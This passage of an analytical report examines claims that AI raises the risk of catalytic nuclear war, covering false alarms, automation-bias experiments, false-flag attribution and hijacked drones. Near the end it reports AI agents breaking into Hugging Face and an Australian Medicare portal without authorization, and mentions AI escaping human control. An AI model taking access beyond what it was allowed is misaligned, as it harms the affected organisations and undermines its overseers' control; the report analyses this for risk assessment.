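The scenarios are strongest in explaining what leaders come to believe, but none explains why an outsider would want a nuclear war, or why leaders who had begun a conventional fight would go on to use nuclear weapons. Some of this is unavoidable in scenarios only a paragraph long. Johnson discusses pressures towards nuclear use elsewhere in the article, but the scenarios don't show how those pressures would lead to a decision to use nuclear weapons. For instance, a state whose conventional and nuclear forces share a command network might fear that an attack on one is an attack on the other.

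### Cheap deceptions and convincing ones

The most serious problem for the second premise is in Johnson's own notes. He writes that a cyberattack on a nuclear command network would require reconnaissance, rehearsal and detailed knowledge of the target's systems, procedures and back-ups, and that opportunistic or less sophisticated groups could not carry one out. In another note, he says that planting a false story on social media is relatively easy but unlikely to increase the risk of catalytic escalation, because the source may not be credible, the timing may be wrong, or someone may detect the fake.

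Together, the notes suggest that any deception capable of starting a war would probably be hard to carry out. AI strengthens the argument to the extent that it makes such deceptions easier. Johnson expects it to, mainly by helping groups distort the information that leaders see. His evidence is that forged images and audio are getting better and easier to make, and that far more people work on producing fakes than on detecting them. This supports the claim that easily made fakes will become more convincing, but it is much weaker support for the claim that a small group could get one into a nuclear warning system, or keep it there while officials compared it with other sources.

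Making a deception easier can also make it less believable. In the drone scenario, B blames A because it thinks only a state could operate such a swarm. Yet Johnson cites experts who expect terrorists and insurgents to be able to field autonomous drones without state help within two decades. Once that happens, B has less reason to blame A. Similarly, officials who know that anyone can forge a video of a general should give such a video less weight. Johnson could reply that frightened people believe what they already expect to see, and his point about existing beliefs is fair. The strength of this objection depends on how much that point applies to a government with professional analysts, and his article contains no experiment that would settle the question.

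At several points, Johnson relies on how easy a scenario is to imagine. After describing a 2014 hoax in which residents of a Louisiana parish received text messages about a toxic chemical leak, he says it is "not difficult to imagine" similar techniques endangering nuclear security. He uses almost the same words about a false-flag operation causing escalation. In the Modern War Institute article, he finds it easy to imagine someone turning a crisis like the one between India and Pakistan in 2019 into an accidental nuclear crisis. In each case he moves from a deception to its military consequences. This is the step that most needs evidence, because a hoax that frightens a town reveals little about what a government would do with its nuclear forces.

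Johnson is more careful than his headline claim suggests. He wants threat assessments to cover the chance of escalation as well as the chance of execution, though he estimates neither. For the deepfake scenario, he notes that the intended victims could discover the forgery at any stage, and that restraint or empathy on either side might prevent the war. He also points out that nobody can calculate the probability of an accidental nuclear war from one component of a command system alone. With these caveats, the article makes a reasonable case for studying the problem but offers very little support for the claim that the danger is growing quickly.

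### Johnson's proposed remedies

Johnson doubts that threats of punishment would stop a group that doesn't care about its own losses, so he proposes making the targets harder to attack and mistakes easier to contain. His suggestions fall into three groups:

- Strengthen the safety of nuclear weapons and the defences of NC3, including with software that detects deepfakes.
- Improve control procedures, for instance with better authentication codes and back-ups for intelligence gathering.
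- Limit the consequences of errors through training, independent sources for checking a threat, and exchanges of data between states after an accident.

He also lists broader changes, such as reducing arsenals, taking weapons off high alert, storing warheads apart from missiles and promising not to use nuclear weapons first.

The technical measures mostly affect execution and belief. Taking weapons off high alert affects the military response and nuclear use by giving leaders time to discover a mistake. This would help whether a forger, a software fault or birds caused the false alarm, so the case for it doesn't depend on Johnson being right about AI. He admits that states may be unable to verify such agreements for technical or political reasons. He also thinks a ban on cyberattacks against NC3 would do little to restrain non-state groups, and that new technical safeguards could introduce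 new vulnerabilities.

In the Modern War Institute version, Johnson suggests using social media as an independent source for checking governments' threat assessments. This looks unwise, because an attacker could easily corrupt that source too. In his scenario about missile movements, the third party plants its forgery on social media.

Johnson also takes from the scholar Robert Ayson the idea that a wrongly accused state might convince its rival that it had not sponsored the attackers, if it could identify them beyond doubt and take military action against them. This would probably take longer than a government with a launch-on-warning posture is prepared to wait.

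### *AI and the Bomb* and Johnson's later work

*AI and the Bomb* (Johnson, 2023) devotes a chapter to catalytic nuclear war and presents it as a new "Nth country problem". The original problem was the Cold War fear that nuclear weapons would spread to more and more states. In the new version, a non-nuclear state or a non-state group could use AI to exploit the arsenals that others already have, according to *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book in Arms Control Today.

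Including non-nuclear states strengthens the argument because a state is more likely than a terrorist group to have the intelligence and technical skill for a convincing deception. But a state also has more to lose, so many of these states would be less likely to attempt one.

The Arms Control Today review calls the book the most important one on preventing nuclear war in recent years. It accepts the catalytic argument but does not discuss how likely a deceived government would be to retaliate. It quotes Johnson's statement that deterrence based on rationality looks increasingly untenable, and presents this as the book's dark conclusion. The statement appears word for word in the 2021 article, so the book restates the earlier argument on at least this point.

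Arms Control Today also notes that Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for AI and related technologies, including cyberspace, GPS and 3D printing. The reviewer does not object, since other prominent writers do the same. But this usage matters for the second premise, because if hacking tools or cheap drones would help a third party without any AI, their spread is not evidence that AI has made catalytic war easier.

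The book also found an audience among people who work on nuclear policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, held a seminar on it. NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence* describes catalytic war as a major theme of the book and reports recommendations very close to those of 2021, with more emphasis on dialogue between states. Johnson ended the seminar by saying that AI could also reduce the risks, for instance by making human error less likely. The academic response to the original article looks more modest. The University of Aberdeen's record lists 15 citations in Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, but gives no date for the count.

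Much of Johnson's other work is about nuclear rivals who escalate without a third party provoking them. Later in 2021 he published *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, on how AI might lead states to cross each other's thresholds unintentionally. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022), he imagined a "flash war" between China and the United States. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel, and each government then follows the advice of an AI system that treats the other side's precautions as preparations for attack. Less than 90 minutes after the collision, the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. Deepfakes and false-flag operations worsen the crisis, but Johnson never identifies who is behind them.

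The 2022 article is also more cautious about the technology. Johnson writes that AI is unlikely to transform strategy on its own, and he expects it to have little effect on nuclear command and control but more on early warning and intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the importance he gave to automation in 2021, unless most of the danger comes from the warning systems. He adds that AI could help protect nuclear weapons from third parties, for example through robots that guard sensitive sites.

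Johnson returned to the subject of deception in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023), where he wrote that false-flag cyber operations, fake news and deepfakes had amplified nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. His examples include Russia's false claim that Ukraine was building a dirty bomb. This is a real case of nuclear disinformation in wartime, but the disinformation came from one of the countries fighting.

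By 2025, Johnson's scenarios no longer included a third party. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson 2025) presents two Taiwan scenarios, one adapted from the 2022 flash war scenario. In the other, which involves no forgery or framing, an AI system on an American warship mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance swarm for an attack and destroys several Chinese assets. China's AI systems recommend responding with a limited nuclear demonstration, and the order goes ahead before the human operators fully understand the situation.

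## False signals in warning and intelligence systems

Johnson's argument depends on a false signal reaching someone who can order an attack. The signal could start in the satellites and radars that detect missiles, in the computers that analyse their data, or in the news, social media and commercial satellite images that leaders and intelligence analysts also see. Writers on catalytic war often treat these three targets as one, although some are much harder to reach than others and they have different safeguards.

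Governments rarely explain publicly how a warning gets from a sensor to a president. The United States did so in 1980, after its computers had falsely reported Soviet attacks. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes each stage in enough detail to show where a false signal could get through and what would normally stop it. The equipment has changed since then, and other nuclear states may have fewer safeguards.

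### From the sensor to the president

The American system started with satellites that detected the heat of a burning rocket motor. Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off similar heat, so a satellite sensitive enough to catch every launch will also produce false alarms. Ground radars checked the satellite's report a few minutes later. A radar detects the missile itself, so whatever caused a false alarm on the satellite probably wouldn't cause one on the radar.

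Suppose, for example, that a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm in one hour out of every 1,000, or about once every six weeks. If the causes are unrelated, both will give a false alarm in the same hour about once every million hours, or once in 114 years. But if both reports pass through the same faulty computer, it can make them wrong together, and the second sensor adds no protection against that fault.

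In 1980, the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four main command posts. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. For an attack by submarine-launched missiles, officers outside NORAD could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the sensor data, which proved very useful.

When something looked suspicious, the duty officers held a "missile display conference". In 1979 and the first half of 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences of this kind and another 147 about possible threats to North America. If the commander of NORAD thought the threat might be real, more senior people joined a "threat assessment conference". Hart and Goldwater list four of these. A falling piece of a rocket caused one, a Soviet training launch caused another, and computer errors caused the other two. The last step was a "missile attack conference"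 with the president, which nobody had ever called.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow sent its data to the live displays. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display showed just what officers would expect from an all-out attack. But the sensors had not detected any missiles.

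The alarm of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed a different attack, while the Pentagon's screen showed something different. A faulty chip in the equipment NORAD used to send messages to the other posts had caused the alarm. The missile count in these messages was normally zero, but the chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens were clear, and its staff could not see the messages they were sending.

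Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were receiving different information. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for a handful of American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Ground radars later detected no missiles.

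Time was very short in all these cases. A land-based missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. The National Security Archive cites an estimate from former CIA director Robert Gates's memoir that a president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

No third party caused any of these false signals, and a deliberate fake would probably be harder to spot than the June 1980 error. A competent deceiver wouldn't show different attacks to different command posts, and false data can look realistic, as it did in November 1979. The most dependable of the three clues that exposed the June error would therefore be that the sensors had detected nothing. To remove that clue too, a deceiver would have to corrupt the sensors' direct reports at the same time as NORAD's analysis.

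A false alarm can also reach senior officials outside the formal procedure. Gates writes that William Odom, a military assistant, telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. A remark by Odom about monitoring that night's conference call, which the National Security Archive also quotes, fits the later date. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski nearly reported an all-out attack to the president even though the command posts doubted the alarm within minutes.

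People disagree about how dangerous these incidents were. Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was nowhere near launching a nuclear war. In 1985, GAO, Congress's audit agency, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is far less serious than ordering it to attack. But even the harmless alarm of June 1980 led to military activity. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because that was the next step in the procedure.

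A rival might notice such activity. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive, journalists later asked whether Soviet officers could see an American alert and respond with their own, and an unnamed defence official could not rule it out. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Faulty chips fail at random, but a third party would presumably choose such a moment to cause a false alarm.

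### Experiments on automation bias

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told President Carter that "human safeguards" would keep future false alarms under control. Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, could weaken those safeguards. It contributed to two accidents involving the American Patriot missile system in 2003, which killed three people. The accidents happened partly because an automated aid made an identification error and operators routinely relied on the automatic settings.

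Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. (This is Lauren Kahn, not the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn.) They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source was described as well tested.

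People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge. These figures include people who correctly changed a wrong answer, so they measure reliance on advice rather than automation bias alone.

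The participants also did little better than chance in practice rounds without time pressure, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would have averaged 2.5. People who are almost guessing have good reason to take advice, so the result may be weak evidence about how trained officers would behave.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, therefore gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the results were:

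| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as an estimated share of rounds where the advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI into an error. This is encouraging, but it rests on only 20 such errors by cadets. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, after far more people had used AI than when the public took it in 2022. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. In their own regression, a person's AI background had no significant effect, which makes the explanation less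 convincing.

The last row probably exaggerates how often people distrusted good advice, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so chance would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 the study counted. If the count does include rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who was right and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

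The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the source of the advice was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Trusting well-tested systems is normally sensible, but an intruder who corrupted a trusted warning system would benefit from its reputation, because officers might be slower to suspect it.

Neither experiment involved missile warnings. The participants worked alone, faced no serious consequences if they were wrong, and formed their own opinion before hearing the AI's. A duty officer can't see the missile and often has only the machine's report to start from, but can consult colleagues and other sensors. Because of these differences, the results could exaggerate or understate the danger in a real command post.

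### Could AI make false alarms rarer?

AI might detect real launches faster, as Horowitz suggests, and it might also prevent many false alarms from reaching the duty officer. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that more sensors, and better ways of combining their data with other information, can help tell real warnings from false ones. Lindsay was writing about digital technology in general, but AI seems well suited to combining different kinds of data.

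The case that AI can reduce false alarms is probably strongest for recognising launches. In 1980, satellites already compared each flash of heat with those of known Soviet missiles, and states have since observed many more test launches and false detections that an AI could learn from. It would have far less data for judging whether a launch was the start of a nuclear war, which is closer to the job of the AI adviser RAND imagined. No public evidence shows how much AI has reduced false alarms in a nuclear warning system.

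Greater accuracy can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who hasn't seen a false alarm for ten years may be more likely to believe the next one than an officer who expects false detections because they happen every day, especially if a third party has designed the alarm to look real. AI could therefore make accidental false alarms much rarer while making a successful deception more dangerous.

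In June 1980, officers found the error by comparing NORAD's analysis with the sensor reports. Strategic Air Command afterwards told its duty officer to make this comparison, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. Officers could not do this if an AI combined everything into a single assessment and they no longer saw the separate reports. The obvious remedy is to keep showing them the original sensor data alongside the AI's conclusion.

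The risk of deception also depends on which data the AI combines. Adding another radar makes deception harder because a deceiver must fool that radar too. Social media or commercial satellite images could help analysts notice a real crisis earlier, but using them would also let outsiders influence the system without breaking into it. This is probably the most plausible way for AI to help a non-state group affect official warnings, though it is an inference from how such systems work, and there is no known case of it.

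### Who could reach each target?

Like Johnson, Lindsay thinks that breaking into a nuclear command network would take detailed knowledge and long preparation. This would be hard even for an agency such as the CIA. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to prepare, and Lindsay expects an operational nuclear force to be a harder target. He concludes that non-state groups are "unlikely to have much capability at all" against such networks and that the most likely intruders are other nuclear powers.

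Part of Lindsay's reasoning is that an intruder would want other weapons to fall back on if the operation failed or the victim discovered it. This wouldn't restrain a group that didn't care about its own survival. Such a group would still face the technical obstacles, but Lindsay wrote in 2019, and AI has since become much better at hacking. An intruder with better tools still wouldn't necessarily know how a secret network works or what its operators would find suspicious, so his argument about the need for this knowledge has probably held up better than his judgement about technical skill.

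States have tried to deceive military systems. Lindsay mentions reports that Israel used a cyber operation to disable Syrian air defences when it bombed a nuclear facility in 2007. This suggests a capable state can interfere with an enemy's defences, but the aim was to hide a real attack. Faking an attack that satellites, radars and several command posts would all confirm is probably harder.

Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and rates the plausibility of each using his own judgement, not an experiment. He gives a low rating to a third party persuading one nuclear state that another is about to attack, and adds that it is hard to explain what the third party would gain. He considers it possible that online events, including those on social media, could confuse leaders and make them more likely to miscalculate.

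Public information is much easier for outsiders to manipulate, since anyone can post a false story or picture. Outsiders have already got the attention of officials and soldiers this way, with a fake story that provoked Pakistan's defence minister in 2016 and false evacuation alerts in South Korea in 2017. Fabricated media also spread during the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan.

A false post can reach a leader without being checked against a second sensor or reviewed by a conference of duty officers. The safeguards Lindsay recommends, such as consulting several advisers, checking other intelligence sources and using a crisis hotline, are less automatic than these checks. But a post, like the one about fabricated missile movements in Johnson's scenario, is much weaker evidence than a missile warning. A launch-on-warning posture depends on sensor reports, which a fake picture does not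 change.

A group might do more damage by making an accidental alarm easier to believe. Officers who had spent the evening reading fabricated reports of enemy preparations might take a faulty satellite reading more seriously. Sagan's argument about alarms during a crisis supports this possibility, but the group could not arrange for an alarm to happen at the right moment. Officers could also still check radar for missiles, as they did before dismissing the alarms of 1979 and 1980, and fabricated reports would not change the radar data.

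### Grading the evidence

The good evidence on sensors and analysis software is about accidents, while the good evidence on public information is about deceptions that reached their audience but are not known to have changed what nuclear forces did.

| Target | False signals so far | Planting by a third party | Access for a non-state group | Effect on nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sensors | Observed, as in 1983 | No known case; imagined | Imagined, and unlikely on Lindsay's account | Observed only for accidents, which people caught |
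| Analysis software | Observed, as in 1979 and 1980 | No known case; inferred from state cyber operations | Imagined for a break-in; inferred where the software uses public data | Trust in AI advice tested, but only on identifying aircraft |
| Public information | Observed, as in 2016 and 2017 | Observed, though the motives are often unclear | Inferred from how easily anyone can publish a fake | Observed for a minister's public threat; imagined for a nuclear launch |

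## Attacks blamed on the wrong state

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack and how confident to be in the answer. A missile's path on radar usually shows where it came from, but a cyberattack or a false order sent to a drone during a war is much harder to trace. A catalytic attacker needs its victim to blame a rival state, and to keep blaming that state until the victim has retaliated.

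### How investigators identify an attacker

To identify an attacker, investigators combine intelligence and motive with technical traces, such as the attacker's code, servers and habits inside a network. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), a paper on using language models for this work, breaks it into tasks such as matching an attacker's behaviour to that of known groups, spotting servers that appeared in earlier attacks, comparing writing and programming styles, and checking whether someone planted the clues. Most of these tasks depend on comparison with past attacks, so they reveal little about a new attacker, and an attacker can use published descriptions of another group to imitate it.

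Intelligence, such as an intercepted message or a report from an informant among the attackers, is harder for an outsider to fake, because the outsider would have to control what one state's spies hear inside the other. But governments rarely publish such intelligence, so nobody else can check their conclusions. Motive is the weakest evidence, since a sensible deceiver will frame a state that already has a reason to attack.

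An attack can be traced correctly to its source and still be blamed on the wrong state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three questions: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one doesn't settle the others. The paper cites the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, showing that an attack came from a government's computers is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that state. An intruder may have taken over the computers, for example.

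### The 2018 Winter Olympics attack

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers that supported the Games. The attackers had made it look like the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

Microsoft's programming tools usually leave a hidden record in a program of the tool versions used to build it. The attackers copied this record from an older piece of Lazarus malware into their own malware. The forgery was convincing at first. Security Affairs quotes the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky as saying that the record matched Lazarus malware completely and overlapped with no other file known to the company.

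Kaspersky's analysts found the match on 13 February, four days after the attack. In *The devil's in the Rich header*, published on the company's Securelist site, they say it seemed too good to be true, so they accused nobody. They then compared the record with the program. The record described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s, but the program contained code that only the 2010 version produces. The analysts also found a second copy of the malware, apparently built less than two hours after the attack hit hotels in the area. Its record looked genuine, probably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

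On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) also warned that the odd mixture of borrowed code might be a false flag. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case study from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, says that within days research teams had found features associated with China, Russia and North Korea.

The forgery had been exposed, but it was still unclear who had made it. A month after the attack, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called the question open, although the company had noticed habits it associated with a Russian-speaking group called Sofacy. By then, two anonymous American intelligence sources had blamed Russia, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky*. U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment dated 15 October 2020, two years and eight months after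 the attack. The indictment accused officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Analysts link Sofacy to a different GRU unit, so Kaspersky's early lead probably pointed to the right country but the wrong unit. The charges have not been tested at trial, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also blamed the GRU with "high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*.

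The suspected motive was that the Olympic authorities had banned Russian athletes from competing under their own flag because of state-sponsored doping. North Korea had a reason not to attack, because its athletes marched with South Korea's at the same ceremony.

Olympic Destroyer's attempt to frame North Korea fooled specialists for only days, though it hid the real attacker for longer. Someone who wants to start a war needs the false blame to last, and this case shows how much can go wrong. Known false flags are mostly failures, because a completely successful one would still be recorded as the work of whoever took the blame. The known cases are therefore weak evidence that false flags usually fail.

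The Olympics case also differs considerably from catalytic escalation. Kaspersky could not fully explain why the attackers imitated Lazarus, and there is no evidence that they wanted a war. The South Korean government did not have to decide that night whether to retaliate, and the country has no nuclear weapons, though its ally the United States does.

### Why a crisis leaves less time

A government can act on much less evidence than prosecutors need in court. Even so, American sources took weeks to blame Russia, which would be a very long time in a nuclear crisis.

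A cyberattack puts pressure on leaders to decide quickly when they fear what might follow. If an attack has disabled a radar, they may think that missiles are next and that they could lose the ability to retaliate while their analysts are still examining the code. If it has only wiped some office computers, the victim loses little by waiting for better evidence.

A crisis also makes good evidence harder to get. The Justice Department thanked authorities in Ukraine, South Korea, New Zealand, Georgia and Britain for their help with the GRU case, along with Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter. A government could not gather that much help in a few hours. The suspected state may hold the best evidence of its own innocence, such as records from its servers, but the victim is least likely to trust evidence from that state.

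In the first hours after an attack, leaders have few technical results and must rely more on intelligence and on who had a motive. In a crisis, the rival always seems to have one. A third party that attacks during a crisis therefore doesn't have to invent a motive for the rival, which would be the strongest argument for blaming it.

### Hijacking one side's weapon

A third party could avoid forging traces by using a weapon that really belongs to the state it wants to frame. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), published two years before Johnson's article on catalytic war, describes how this might happen with autonomous weapons. The third party in this scenario is an enemy of both nuclear-armed states and expects to benefit if the two fight each other.

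Suppose states B and C are fighting a limited war in which each bombs the other's front-line troops but not its early-warning radars or nuclear bases. During heavy fighting, state A hacks one of B's autonomous drones and sends it to attack an early-warning radar in C. C examines the wreckage and finds a drone of B's design that took off from B's territory. The evidence is genuine, and C correctly identifies the drone as B's, but it wrongly concludes that B ordered the attack.

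Horowitz and colleagues argue mainly that, at the height of the fighting, C would have little time to work out where the attack came from or what it was for, and that the same confusion would help A stay anonymous. They think the speed of warfare with AI and the two sides' unfamiliarity with autonomous weapons would make these problems worse.

For the plan to work, several things must be true:

- B and C are still sparing some important targets. If they are already bombing everything, one more strike changes little.
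- A can get into the weapon's controls during a war, and knows C well enough to pick a target that matters and is within range.
- B doesn't notice in time to recall or destroy the weapon.
- C concludes that B ordered the strike, and doesn't put it down to a malfunction or a mistake.
- C retaliates before B can persuade it otherwise.

The first condition describes most limited wars. The second is the hardest to meet, and Horowitz and colleagues give no example of anyone meeting it. They call autonomous systems a "particularly viable option" for a third party, which seems too strong. A state at war would guard its drones' communications against its declared enemy, and those defences would also obstruct A. The owner could cut the links and leave the weapon to operate alone, but Horowitz and colleagues point out that this would close only some routes into the system and leave the owner unable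 to recall the weapon.

Unfamiliarity with autonomous weapons might also help keep the peace. If C knows that such weapons sometimes attack the wrong thing, it may accept that this one did. But B would also call the strike a mistake if it had ordered it. To prove its innocence, B might have to show C its control records during a war, which would reveal how its weapons work. B might not even know there had been an intruder.

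No known case matches this mechanism. Horowitz and colleagues cite an American RQ-170 stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011 to show that encrypted links and fail-safe systems cannot guarantee control, but nobody used that drone to attack a third country. They also consider the worst case, the hijacking of an uncrewed vehicle that carries nuclear weapons, but call it less likely. For now the scenario belongs in the imagined grade, though it rests on a reasonable inference that remotely controlled machines are open to intrusion.

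The scenario also stops well short of nuclear war. In Horowitz and colleagues' account, it leads first to a larger conventional war, which then makes nuclear use more likely. That already counts as catalytic escalation under the definitions used here.

### When each state blames the other

A double-sided attack, like the one in Johnson's cyber scenario, makes each state's denials less believable to the other. If C tells B that it did nothing, B may see C's angry accusation an hour earlier as an excuse prepared in advance. Each government also puts its forces on alert in response to real damage, but to the other side the alert looks like the next stage of an attack.

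Attacking both states instead of one makes the third party more likely to fool at least one government, but also more likely to have the forgery discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government has a 30% chance of believing the deception and retaliating, and a 40% chance of discovering the forgery first. If the two governments' outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is fooled rises from 30% to 51%, and the chance that at least one discovers the forgery rises from 40% to 64%. One fooled government may be enough to start a war, since its retaliation gives the other a real attack to answer. Whether one government's discovery is enough to stop the war depends on whether it can convince the other.

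Two attacks also leave two sets of traces. If B and C compared them, they might notice the same tools, timing or mistakes. Two rivals who each suffer a mysterious attack on the same night have good reason to suspect a common enemy. But to compare traces, each would have to tell the other how an intruder got into its military networks, which hostile governments would find very hard to do quickly, even if both suspected the truth.

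No case like this is known between two nuclear-armed states, but Russian hackers and the Lazarus group have each tried to frame the other. SecurityWeek raises the possibility that the Russians behind Olympic Destroyer framed Lazarus because Lazarus had earlier tried to pin one of its own campaigns on Russian hackers. Each group acted for its own purposes, with no outsider involved, but the attempts show that the techniques needed to frame either side exist.

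The Olympics malware contained clues pointing to several culprits at once. This helps an attacker who only wants to escape blame, but a catalytic attacker needs the victim to blame one particular country. A government that suspects three countries equally is less likely to bomb any of them.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

All these cases involve a deliberate plot. But an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, can now also break into a computer without its owner asking it to. The victim might correctly trace the intrusion to a company in a rival state but wrongly conclude that the rival's government was behind it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, describes a powerful AI outside human control as a new kind of threat that deterrence might not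 work against. This argument is about the future. Two incidents in 2026 involved much more limited systems and are useful here only as evidence about delay.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. (Fortune (2026) dates the start to 9 July.) Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew by then that an autonomous system was responsible, but not which AI model was involved. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, contacted Hugging Face that day without realising that its own agents had done it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates that realisation to 20 July, about nine days after the intrusion began, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about something it had found in its own investigation.

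Both companies are American and wanted to find the answer, and neither had planned the attack. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why it still took so long. The victim of an AI agent can see what the agent did but not whose account it was running on. The model's supplier has records of the account but may not know about the harm. In the Hugging Face case, the answer was found only when the two investigations came together.

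The other incident took longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the access by Australian dates, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. OpenAI has said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

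OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also accepted that the government might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. OpenAI then changed its monitoring and reported a later incident to the state of New South Wales much faster, within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

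Neither incident involved a nuclear crisis or led one state to accuse another. Both victims were in countries friendly to the United States, where people had reason to believe an American company's explanation. The Russian or Chinese government might not believe it, particularly if the intrusion had reached a military network. An intrusion that nobody notices cannot provoke anyone, so the dangerous case would be one that a government discovers during a confrontation, before the company with the innocent explanation has checked its own records.

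Such an event would not always count as catalytic. If the agent belongs to C's armed forces and attacks B without orders, the attack is accidental escalation between two rivals. An agent run by a private company or a foreign laboratory is closer to a third party, but if the company is based in C, B's government may not care about the distinction.

### Does AI help the deceiver or the investigator?

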